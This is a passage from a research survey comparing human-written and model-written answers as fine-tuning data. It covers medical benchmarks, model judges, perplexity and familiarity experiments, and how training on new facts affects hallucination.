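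Under this system, a correct but brief answer can score badly. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on training a medical model, found that most of the points its starting model lost were for leaving out things the rubric required, and few were for doing things the rubric penalized. If the doctors lost points in the same way, their answers were mostly incomplete rather than wrong. A doctor writing to a colleague may reasonably skip what the colleague already knows, but the answer then gets no credit for it.

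OpenAI chose difficult cases. About a third of the tasks came from red teaming, in which doctors looked for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they would in an even sample. Selecting tasks that models do badly on should lower the models' scores more than the doctors'. The length adjustment probably also favors the doctors, since models tend to write long answers. So neither design choice explains why the doctors scored below most of the models, and the models' lead could be larger on everyday questions.

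Other features of the test may favor OpenAI's models. The company built the benchmark, and GPT-5.4 grades the answers, including its own. Cruz and Rey-Blanco cite research showing that model judges can prefer text from models in their own family. They also point out that OpenAI published no confidence intervals. For their own medical system, they estimate a standard error of about 2.3 points. GPT-5.4's lead over the doctors was 4.4 points, less than twice that error.

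How much of the conversation a system receives can matter even more. In 115 of the tasks, the user sends a follow-up message. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco gave their system only the last message instead of the whole conversation, its score fell from 58.5 to 52.2. They could not find out which method OpenAI had used. The safest reading is therefore that plain GPT-5.4 and the doctors are roughly level. Differences in set-up are less likely to explain the clinician version's 15-point lead.

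The length penalty also has problems. Cruz and Rey-Blanco cut their system's average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and its score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. The smaller penalty alone should have added about 4.7 points, so the shorter answers apparently earned less credit for their content. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, the shorter ones scored lower than the long ones. Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that the penalty can discourage a writer from including references, caveats or a patient's contraindications. They work for TietAI, which makes the system, but their objection applies to human writers as much as to models.

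### Newer models, and what they are worse at

Scores have risen since April. The system in *MDIA*, which runs on Google's Gemini models, reached 62.7 in May. In July, *Cura 1T* reported 66.2 for a further-trained version of the open model Kimi-K2.6, which originally scored 50.3. In both cases, the developers tested their own systems.

An outside group published a broader test in November. *InclusionMed* (2026) ran 22 models on HealthBench Professional and four other medical benchmarks, then broke down the results of the ten best overall into five categories of healthcare work. GPT-6 Astra scored above 61 in every category, so its overall score must also be above 61, which is higher than GPT-5.4's score with the clinician workspace. But Qwen3.8 Max scored below the doctors' average of 43.7 in three categories, including treatment planning, so whether a model writes better answers than doctors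 still depends on the model.

The ten models were also better at some skills than others.

| Skill | Median score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 69.1 | 51.3 | 82.0 |
| Medical understanding | 60.5 | 47.6 | 64.6 |
| Evidence-based medicine | 58.7 | 38.5 | 63.1 |
| Clinical decision-making | 55.5 | 41.9 | 63.6 |
| Safety and ethics | 48.8 | 21.0 | 62.5 |
| Medical calculation | 47.0 | 27.6 | 56.3 |

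All ten models did best at communicating with patients, the skill a non-specialist can judge most easily, so a reader with no medical training could overestimate their other skills. When the rubric items are grouped by what they test, the models did worst at gathering information and asking for clarification, with a median pass rate of 66%. A student model trained to imitate a teacher's confident answers to incomplete questions will learn not to ask for the missing information. *InclusionMed* has no doctors' scores for these categories, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better in them.

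### Whole pieces of work

HealthBench Professional tasks require a single reply. Much professional work involves finding information, using software and producing a finished document, and a model that writes good replies may not be as good at this. GPT-6 Astra had the highest HealthBench Professional score in all six medical specialties that *InclusionMed* names. On PhysicianBench, where a model has to look things up in a patient's record, take actions and document them, it completed only 46 of 100 cases, while Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62. A case counts as completed only if the model passes every check.

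GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience contributed tasks based on their own jobs, along with the documents, spreadsheets or other files they had produced. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's version with the human one, without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as the professional's or better in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Both figures include ties, as LIMA's headline figures did, so they overstate how often the model's work was better.

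GDPval's average may not be the most useful one. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that GDPval was wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their benchmark concentrates on areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and law, where they expect the most advanced models to matter most. An average over occupations is also of limited use to a developer commissioning demonstrations, who needs results for each field.

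Tests by the research group Epoch AI were less favorable to the models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of human work. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

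A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the successors of those two. None met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores on Epoch's index of general benchmarks are almost the same. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

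These results are compatible with GDPval's. A model can produce better work than a particular professional and still fall short of what an employer wants. The doctors in HealthBench Professional averaged 43.7, so they would have failed any test that required most of the available points. Epoch applied its own standards to its own kind of work, so its results may not hold for an accountant or a nurse. But they suggest that human demonstrations are most likely to be better than a model's in long tasks that require judgment about what matters and a willingness to discard a first draft. Models do best on short answers to self-contained questions, which make up most of the older SFT datasets.

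### When models judge human writing

Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, whereas many studies rely on model judges. Hong found that the models preferred their own output even when the human work was better.

In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this question using an earlier generation of models. They collected 438 instructions with human-written answers, most of them from No Robots, and had four judge models compare these with model-written answers. Every judge strongly preferred the models' answers.

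They then tried using the human answers as references for the judge models. For each instruction, they paired answers from four models with one from a fifth, making 1,752 pairs, and had four people choose the better answer in each pair. The judge models chose from the same pairs, first without help and then with the human-written answer in the prompt. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the people. Random choice agreed with them 48.2% of the time, and one person agreed with the other three 67.0% of the time.

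| Judge | No reference | Human answer as reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1, smallest version | 58.7% | 56.8% |

Three of the four judges improved when given a reference, and the fourth was probably too weak to make use of it. Human-written references worked better than GPT-4 Turbo's for every judge. The benefit was greatest where answers could be checked. On questions about a supplied passage, the larger Llama judge's agreement with people rose from 64.8% to 73.0%, but it fell slightly on brainstorming.

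The human answers lost when judges compared them directly with models' answers, but the judges were more accurate when given those same human answers as references. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the judges favor the style of model-written text and overlook other qualities, such as correctness. In the warfarin example, a judge might prefer six tidy paragraphs to the pharmacist's short reply. With that reply as a reference, the judge could detect that only one of two long answers warns about ibuprofen in cold remedies.

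The experiment doesn't prove that the judges were wrong to prefer the models' answers, because the people in the study never saw the human-written answers. Contractors wrote many of those, and some of the models may have written better ones. Having people compare the human and model answers blind would have settled this.

Until such a test exists for a given dataset, a model judge's verdict that model-written answers are better is weak evidence. A detailed rubric makes the verdict more trustworthy if the rubric is good. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a finding that replacing model-written criteria with experts' criteria made judges about 27% more accurate. This counts in favor of HealthBench Professional, where the doctors' criteria limit how much the grader can reward style alone.

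### Why a better answer may teach less

Graders judge an answer on its own, but its value in training depends on how it differs from what the student model would have written. This helps explain why the strongest teachers in the studies from the previous section did not produce the best students, and why s1 could learn from reasoning that often reached a wrong answer.

Suppose a student model answers the warfarin question twenty times and is graded on the earlier ten-point rubric (five for the bleeding warning, three for a substitute, two for cold remedies). Every answer warns about bleeding and suggests paracetamol but omits cold remedies, so each scores 8. A hurried pharmacist mentions bleeding and cold remedies but forgets to name a substitute, and scores 7. Although the pharmacist's answer scores lower, it can teach the student about cold remedies, which training on even the best of the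 model's own answers can't do.

*Cura 1T* reports this limit. When the developers sampled several answers to each HealthBench task from Kimi-K2.6, the best scored little more than the average, so choosing among them soon stopped helping. They then trained the model on examples designed to correct its omissions. Its score on HealthBench Professional rose from 50.3 to 60.1, but scores on the tasks where it got worse fell by 25 points, and the developers discarded that version. For a second attempt with the same aim, they removed boilerplate text from medical chart templates, added cleaner examples and trained for less time. This version scored 63.4. Because they made these changes together, the effect of each is unknown, but the results show that examples can supply the missing content and still make the model worse at some tasks.

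A good answer may also depend on a tool the student doesn't have. ChatGPT for Clinicians can search the medical literature before it answers. If a developer trains a student on those answers but gives it no search tool, the student has to produce the citations from memory and may learn to invent them. The same problem arises when a doctor looks up a dose online while writing a demonstration. The developer could include the search and its results in the demonstration, but then the student needs a search tool too.

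Wording also matters, because a doctor's terse prose may be much less familiar to the student model than another model's prose. A panel of doctors could agree on which answer is better and still be unable to predict which would make the better demonstration. A developer has to find that out by training one copy of the student on each kind of answer and comparing the results.

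## Training on human and model answers to the same questions

Ren and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same questions, each with answers from a different author, and compared the copies' test scores. Because only the answers varied, they account for the differences between the copies. In most experiments of this kind, models learn more from model-written answers than from human-written ones. Researchers disagree about why, and few of the human answers they have tested resemble a careful expert's reply to a user.

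### People against GPT-4 and Claude 3.5

Ren and colleagues chose five datasets that came with full human solutions. They took 1,000 training questions each from GSM8K, the algebra section of MATH, and ECQA, and 374 from MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems. HumanEval, a similar set, has only 164 problems, so they trained on one half, tested on the other, and then swapped the halves. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the same questions without seeing the human solutions, although for ECQA the researchers gave them the correct option to explain. The models they trained were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-chat.

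The table shows each student's accuracy on the task it trained on. Ren and colleagues did not report how the students scored on the two coding sets before training.

| Task | Student | Untrained | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude 3.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral | 41.3% | 43.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| GSM8K | Llama | 35.0% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| Algebra | Mistral | 18.5% | 20.6% | 30.2% | 27.7% |
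| Algebra | Llama | 12.5% | 12.6% | 15.0% | 13.7% |
| ECQA | Mistral | 50.4% | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| ECQA | Llama | 59.7% | 63.1% | 65.6% | 67.8% |
| HumanEval | Mistral | – | 32.3% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| HumanEval | Llama | – | 14.6% | 15.9% | 14.0% |
| MBPP | Mistral | – | 27.6% | 35.4% | 37.0% |
| MBPP | Llama | – | 20.0% | 20.2% | 20.4% |

Training on human answers gave worse results than training on model answers in 19 of the 20 comparisons, but several of Llama's results on code are effectively ties. On MBPP, its three scores differ by at most two of the 500 test problems. On HumanEval, Llama solved one more problem after training on human solutions than on Claude's, and two fewer than on GPT-4's. Mistral accounts for the large differences, especially in mathematics, where training on 1,000 human solutions was barely better than no training.

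The effect on other tasks was sometimes larger. After training on human algebra solutions, Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 41.3% to 26.4%. After training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems, it rose to 55.3%, above the 43.4% that Mistral reached by training on GSM8K's own human solutions. Llama's GSM8K score fell to 13.2% after training on human ECQA explanations, but rose slightly, to 37.9%, after training on GPT-4's. There were exceptions, such as Llama scoring slightly higher on GSM8K after training on human algebra solutions (36.0%) than on GPT-4's (35.0%) or Claude's (31.7%).

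GPT-4's answers worked better as training data even though they were correct less often than the human solutions, which were the datasets' reference answers. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, a 2025 follow-up by Ren and two colleagues, reports that the same version of GPT-4 got 82.5% of the algebra training problems and 92.1% of the GSM8K training problems right. Removing its wrong answers changed Mistral's scores by a point or less.

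### Familiarity or extra detail

Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since the human solutions had much higher perplexity. This would also help explain why performance on other tasks fell, because training on unfamiliar text changes the model more, and larger changes are more likely to disrupt abilities that the training data does not exercise.

An alternative explanation is that models write out more steps. GPT-4's algebra solutions averaged 329 tokens, twice the length of the human ones. A student model that learns to write intermediate steps can use them in its later calculations. To test this explanation, the researchers had GPT-4 produce several versions of the answers and trained Mistral on each. The table shows the results for algebra.

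| Training answers | Average length (tokens) | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 163 | 5.83 | 20.6% |
| Human solutions in GPT-4's own words | 267 | 3.51 | 31.0% |
| Human solutions with steps added, wording mostly kept | 370 | 2.65 | 21.0% |
| The same, with more detail in each step | 484 | 2.62 | 22.3% |
| GPT-4's direct answers | 329 | 2.20 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4's answers when asked for step-by-step detail | 452 | 2.25 | 23.9% |

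The longest answers, human solutions that GPT-4 had expanded to 484 tokens, taught Mistral much less than GPT-4's shorter direct answers did, which suggests that detail was not the main cause. Ren and colleagues suggest that too much detail can complicate the student model's reasoning.

The results in the same table are hard to explain by familiarity, at least as measured by perplexity. The expanded human solutions had lower perplexity than the version in GPT-4's own words, yet the student trained on them scored about nine points lower. For the own-words version, GPT-4 was instructed to keep the human solution's logic, and the student trained on it did as well as the one trained on GPT-4's direct answers. In algebra, the problem was evidently how the mathematicians wrote up their solutions rather than the methods they used.

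On GSM8K, Claude and GPT-4 each restated the human solutions in their own words, at almost the same average length (160 and 157 tokens). Mistral scored 61.4% after training on Claude's version, which had a perplexity of 2.90, and 47.1% after training on GPT-4's, which had a perplexity of 4.77. Because the reasoning and length were nearly constant, the Mistral result seems to strongly support familiarity as the explanation, but the Llama result goes against it. Llama scored 36.1% with Claude's more familiar version and 39.4% with GPT-4's.

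A further experiment varied perplexity more deliberately. The researchers had GPT-4 and Claude each paraphrase their own answers, then put the lower-perplexity version of each answer in one training set and the higher-perplexity version in another. Across two student models, two answer-writing models and three tasks, training on the lower-perplexity set produced higher scores in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 10.7 points. Mistral scored 30.3% on algebra when trained on the lower-perplexity versions of GPT-4's answers and 23.1% when trained on the higher-perplexity versions. Some of this difference may reflect clarity, since a paraphrase can also be clumsier than the original.

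The paraphrases also show that familiarity is only part of the explanation. GPT-4's less familiar GSM8K answers had a higher perplexity for Mistral than the human solutions did (5.58 versus 4.54), yet Mistral scored 54.7% after training on them, compared with 43.4% after training on the human solutions. GPT-4's lead shrank from 16 points to 11 when its answers no longer had the lower perplexity.

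### Mistral rewrites the human solutions

GPT-4 is much better at math than Mistral, so its rewrites could add knowledge as well as change the style. Ren and colleagues therefore had Mistral rewrite the human solutions. They showed it two of its own correct answers beside the human solutions to the same problems, then asked it to rewrite the other human solutions in the same style. A program kept only the rewrites that still ended in the right answer, which were 91.2% for ECQA, 73.7% for GSM8K and 24% for algebra. They left Llama out because it could not follow the instructions well enough.

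Training on these rewrites brought Mistral to 51.0% on GSM8K, up from 43.4% with the original solutions, and to 69.0% on ECQA, up from 68.0%. The GSM8K comparison is not quite fair, because the rewritten set was missing a quarter of the problems, presumably the harder ones. For algebra, the researchers used the same 240 or so problems in both sets. The model scored 19.6% after training on the rewrites and 17.4% after training on the originals, a difference of about 17 test questions out of 752. No stronger model contributed to the rewrites, so this small gain supports the idea that wording itself matters.

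### Self-aligned perplexity

Perplexity is an imperfect measure of familiarity because it depends on exact wording. A student might often give the same explanation in slightly different words, yet assign a low probability to the particular sentence in front of it. The follow-up paper proposes a definition that allows for this:

$$F(\hat y)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[s(y,\hat y)\right]$$

$\hat y$ is the candidate training answer, $y$ is an answer sampled from the student, and $s$ measures how similar the two are in meaning. Familiarity, $F$, is the average similarity between the candidate and the student's own answers. If $s$ counts only identical texts as similar, $F$ reduces to the student's probability of generating the candidate, which perplexity tracks.

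Calculating this average directly would take a lot of compute, so the researchers approximate it with what they call self-aligned perplexity. The student first answers a different question, and the researchers put that answer, $e$, in the prompt as an example of style. They then compute the candidate's perplexity as usual, except that each token's probability is $p_\theta(\hat y_t\mid e,x,\hat y_{<t})$, which depends on $e$ as well as on the question and the earlier tokens.

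An example in the prompt makes text that resembles it more probable and other text less probable. On ECQA, without an example, Mistral's perplexity was 4.94 on deliberately repetitive answers and 5.55 on GPT-4o's ordinary answers. With one of GPT-4o's ordinary answers as the example, perplexity rose to 5.62 on the repetitive answers and fell to 4.77 on the ordinary ones. In actual use the example comes from the student, so the measure favors candidates written the way the student writes.

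The researchers used self-aligned perplexity, measured on 50 sample answers per method, to choose among several ways of having models write the training data. Across all tasks and three student models, the chosen methods averaged 64.2%, compared with 63.5% for always using Claude's direct answers and 63.0% for the average method. On tasks where the choice mattered, the measure's ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.42 with their true ranking. Training a student on 100 examples from each method gave lower correlations, 0.22 or 0.36 depending on the settings. Self-aligned perplexity is therefore useful as a first screen that needs few sample answers, but it leaves much of the difference between training sets unexplained.

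The follow-up also repeated the comparison between human and model answers with newer students. Each score is an average over three training runs.

| Student | GSM8K, human | GSM8K, GPT-4o | ECQA, human | ECQA, GPT-4o | MBPP, human | MBPP, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 67.8% | 81.6% | 70.1% | 74.0% | 44.5% | 48.2% |
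| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 89.7% | 79.3% | 79.4% | 59.0% | 59.1% |

Whether a human or a model wrote the answers made no difference for Qwen2.5, probably because it had little left to learn from these datasets. The researchers found that the source of the answers hardly mattered on any task where training a student on 1,000 examples instead of 100 improved its accuracy by less than 2%. A tie between human and model answers may therefore mean only that the student learned nothing from either.

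### Terse solutions and base models

The human answers in these experiments do not represent expert-written demonstrations well. They were written as reference solutions for a dataset, not as replies to someone who wanted help. GSM8K's solutions contain calculator marks, such as "3\*2=<<3\*2=6>>6 pages a week" in a problem about writing letters. One of the algebra solutions gives a single line of calculation, then the word "OR" and a second method. Part of the apparent weakness of human writing in these experiments therefore comes from the datasets used.

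The students were also chat models, which had already learned a particular way of answering. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. A larger Gemma model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers built one training set from solutions with correct final answers and another from solutions with wrong final answers.

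Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B each reached a best score of 23% on MATH when trained on model-written solutions, compared with 17% and 19% when trained on human solutions. The scores with human solutions were no higher than those the models achieved before fine-tuning, with four worked examples in their prompts. Gemma even improved more from wrong model-written solutions than from correct human ones. Chandra and colleagues offer two reasons: the model-written text was more familiar to the models, as its lower loss at the start of training indicates, and a solution with a wrong result usually contains many valid steps. They also found that training on the human solutions worked better after a model had paraphrased them.

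Correctness still mattered a good deal on Countdown, a harder task in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones, and the other two student models showed similar gaps. The same writer produced both sets, so they should have been about equally familiar to the students. A base model can apparently learn the general form of a worked solution from flawed examples, but on Countdown it learned much more from correct ones.

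Training settings can also favor one source of answers. Ren and colleagues used the same settings for nearly every run, and a learning rate (the size of each training step) that suits GPT-4's prose may be too high for less familiar text. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) avoided this by tuning the settings separately for the original and model-written data. They compared 1,000 original "seed" answers with GPT-4o or o3-mini answers to the same questions on four reasoning tasks, training a different student model for each task. The model-written answers gave large improvements on all four.

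Kessler and colleagues found that for Llama 3 on the easier MATH problems, the best learning rate for the seed solutions was one hundredth of the best rate for the synthetic data. The student seems to have done best when it learned as little as possible from the human solutions. On GSM8K, the best rate was the same for both, and training on the synthetic answers still gave better results, so tuning does not remove the gap. Kessler and colleagues attribute this advantage to better formatting and step-by-step reasoning rather than familiarity, but they did not test the two explanations against each other. Their other two tasks, arithmetic puzzles and computer-generated logic puzzles, are less relevant to human writing.

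### Competition mathematicians against a reasoning model

A fairer test would use skilled people who write their answers for the purpose of training a model. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) came close to this at NVIDIA in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. Their volunteers, former mathematics competitors who were by then students, professors and engineers, solved 50 difficult problems and recorded their thinking in great detail. They were told not to copy the style of reasoning models. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview solved the same problems, and the researchers kept one correct solution to each, about as long as the human one. They then trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each set of solutions and tested it on 256 recent competition problems.

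In the table, single-attempt accuracy is an average over 64 attempts. In the majority column, a problem counts as solved if the most common of the 64 answers is correct.

| Training answers | Examples | Average length (tokens) | Single attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (worked examples in the prompt) | – | – | 5.4% | 13.3% |
| Volunteers, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
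| Volunteers, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, edited by a chat model | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

Training on the mathematicians' solutions helped the student model barely more than putting worked examples in its prompt, while training on QwQ's solutions more than tripled its single-attempt accuracy. Terse human answers might explain Ren and colleagues' result, but they can't explain this one, because the mathematicians' solutions were long, detailed and written by capable people.

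The volunteers revised their work three times to close the gap, but none of the revisions helped. They first added headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles, then sections that tried special cases. Du and colleagues had noticed that people usually write up a solution after finding it, and so tend to state conclusions before the steps that support them. In the third revision, the volunteers therefore tried to present each step in the order a solver would discover it. A person who reconstructs a search from memory will leave out most of the dead ends and small checks, which QwQ's text includes because QwQ writes it while searching.

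Familiarity may also have helped here, because QwQ and the student are both Qwen models. When a Qwen chat model edited the fourth version, single-attempt accuracy more than doubled, even though the edited solutions were less than half as long. But familiarity alone would not explain why QwQ's solutions did so much better than those of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which comes from the same family and supplied 50 times as many examples. Something about how QwQ reasons, such as the way it tests and abandons ideas, must also have contributed.

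The study is also a limited test of experts. The student trained on only 50 examples, going through all of them at each of 50 steps, with the same settings for every author. The result applies to one skill, extended reasoning about problems with a numerical answer, which models had learned through reinforcement learning and which people rarely write down. It is weak evidence about a pharmacist's answer on warfarin, which is valuable because it contains a fact the student might not know.

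Two studies of model-written reasoning disagree about how much it helps to train a student model on reasoning that is familiar to it. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), students learned more from their own reasoning traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The paper attributes this to differences in notation, level of abstraction and step size, which require a student to change its style while also improving its reasoning. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces reached a much lower training loss than students trained on those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but did worse on new problems. R1's traces often included redundant lines of exploration, and the students learned to produce them too. Selecting a better subset of R1's traces raised the average score on five benchmarks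 by 3.6%.

### Where human answers train better

Human answers are better training data when the model's reasoning is unsound and the available check can't detect it. Ren and colleagues had Mistral answer each ECQA question up to five times and trained it on answers that had the correct option. Its accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 68.0% when it trained on the human explanations. Many of the model's answers had reached the right option by bad reasoning, which is easy to do with only five options. In algebra, where a lucky guess is much less likely, Mistral's accuracy was 25.7% after training on its own correct answers and 20.6% after training on the human solutions.

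Some datasets offer only a label, such as the number of the correct option. In the 2025 follow-up, training on these labels sometimes led to better scores on the task itself than training on a model's worked answers. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, Mistral scored 77.2% after training on labels and 65.9% after training on GPT-4o's answers. But training on labels could badly hurt performance on other tasks. When Mistral trained on labels for DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, it scored 7.6% on GSM8K, compared with 54.2% after training on GPT-4o's answers. Mistral had presumably learned to answer without working anything out. Labels don't demonstrate how to help anyone, so their better scores are weak evidence in favor of human writing.

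Human-written answers are more likely to have an advantage in creative writing. The experiments above score a final answer, and familiar wording helps the student reach it. In a story or a toast, the most familiar phrase is often the dullest, so the familiarity that makes model-written text easy to learn could be a defect. In *COIG-Writer* (2025), a model trained only on a specialized dataset of Chinese creative writing won 35.8% of pairwise comparisons. Adding 5,000 general examples brought it level, and *COIG-Writer* estimates that a stable benefit requires about 20,000, or 12 for every creative example. The study varied the mixture of data but not who wrote the stories, so it doesn't show whether a novelist's work would train a better storyteller than a model's.

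*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on answers from either one teacher model or several, then measured their perplexity on human-written examples from the Dolly dataset. Students with one teacher predicted the human text less well than students with several. This suggests that a text's familiarity to a model depends partly on the model's earlier training. Fine-tuning a student on one model's answers first may therefore make it harder for the student to learn from human demonstrations added later.

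### Human prompts with model answers

The comparisons so far kept the questions fixed and varied the answers. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) asked whether people should still write the questions. They took about 454,000 opening messages from real conversations between people and chatbots, discarded the chatbots' replies, and had Llama 3.1 405B or Gemma 2 27B write new ones. They mainly compared the resulting datasets with Magpie, a family of datasets in which a model writes the prompts as well. To produce a prompt, a program gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues with a message that a user might send.

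Three of four students did better with the human prompts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Qwen2.5-7B gained the most, scoring 7.10 with the human prompts and 5.61 with the strongest Magpie set. The exception, OLMo 2 13B, scored 6.49 with the human prompts and 6.85 with Magpie. The human prompts improved its score on the first turn but lowered it on the second, probably because that Magpie set includes longer conversations and the human-prompt set does not.

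These datasets differed in size, and some also differed in who wrote the answers. Ma and colleagues therefore ran two comparisons in which both sets of prompts had the same answering model and the same number of examples, and they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each set. With about 49,000 answers by Llama 3.1 405B, the model trained on human prompts scored 6.20 and the one trained on Magpie's prompts scored 5.61. With 200,000 answers by Gemma 2 27B, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. The researchers conclude that the prompts alone caused these differences. That is slightly too strong, because they chose the highest-scoring examples from their larger pool, and the 49,000 were the top ninth of that pool. But the human prompts gave better results with both answering models, and people's real requests probably cover needs that model-written prompts would miss.

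The source of the answers mattered more than the source of the prompts. The same student model scored 4.15 when trained on the original chatbot replies to these human prompts, even though the researchers had used a model to pick the best reply wherever there were several. It scored 6.82 when trained on Llama 3.1 405B's new answers to the prompts. Most of the original replies were from mid-2023, so this gap reflects about a year of progress in models.

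Ma and colleagues also translated the human prompts into Japanese and had the same two models answer them. Student models trained on these answers followed Japanese instructions much better and did well on role-play and science questions, but remained weak on questions about Japanese culture. Neither the translated prompts nor the answering models had supplied that knowledge, which a Japanese writer could have provided.

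## Adapting expert demonstrations to the model being trained

Even if a Japanese writer had supplied the missing cultural knowledge, Ma and colleagues' student models might not have learned it well. An expert's text can suit a model badly because it has an unfamiliar style, omits reasoning, or contains facts the model doesn't know. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, an unfamiliar style made training less effective, and rewording the answers removed much of this effect. Missing reasoning and unknown facts are harder to deal with because they concern the answer's content.

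### Reasoning the expert leaves out

A pharmacist who writes "No, he shouldn't take ibuprofen" may have weighed the dose, the patient's age and the alternatives without recording any of it. A model trained on such answers learns to give the conclusion directly. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, which normally reasons at length, on medical answers without reasoning traces. Its accuracy on clinical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. The SFT loss penalizes every reasoning token that the reference answer lacks, so the model lost some of its useful habit of reasoning at length while learning to imitate correct answers.

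### Facts the model doesn't know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when demonstrations contain new facts. They used short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" and a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. To find out which questions the model could already answer, they gave it each one with ten different sets of worked examples, taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. They called a fact unknown if none of these answers was correct, as was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

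The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it got more of the test questions wrong. A simple linear formula described test accuracy, in percent, quite well:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$|D|$ is the number of training examples, and each $N$ counts the examples of that type that the model has learned to answer. If half the dataset is unknown to the model, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a dataset was 43.0% when the researchers stopped training at the best moment and 38.8% after 50 passes through the data.

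Much of the damage was to facts the model already knew. When the researchers trained it only on unknown facts for 50 passes, its accuracy on the test questions it had originally known best was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when they stopped early. Training on facts the model sometimes got right led to the highest accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. Expert answers may therefore help most when they confirm facts the model already gets right some of the time.

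Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early, removing the unknown facts, and replacing their answers with "I don't know" each limited the harm. When trained on the "I don't know" answers, the model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, however long it was trained. But at the early stopping point it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% without the "I don't know" answers.

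### Why new facts damage old ones

One explanation is that a model repeatedly trained to state facts it hasn't learned may learn to guess. Gekhman and colleagues favored this account because the harm spread to unrelated types of question. The spread may also have another cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

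Later experiments suggest that new facts interfere with known ones when the names involved are similar. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a small Qwen2.5 model the countries of invented places. Some had names like "Bergadena", made from parts of real place names, and others had codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real facts by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a general habit of guessing should have done similar harm. On this account, new facts in a pharmacist's demonstrations would be risky because many drug names resemble one another.

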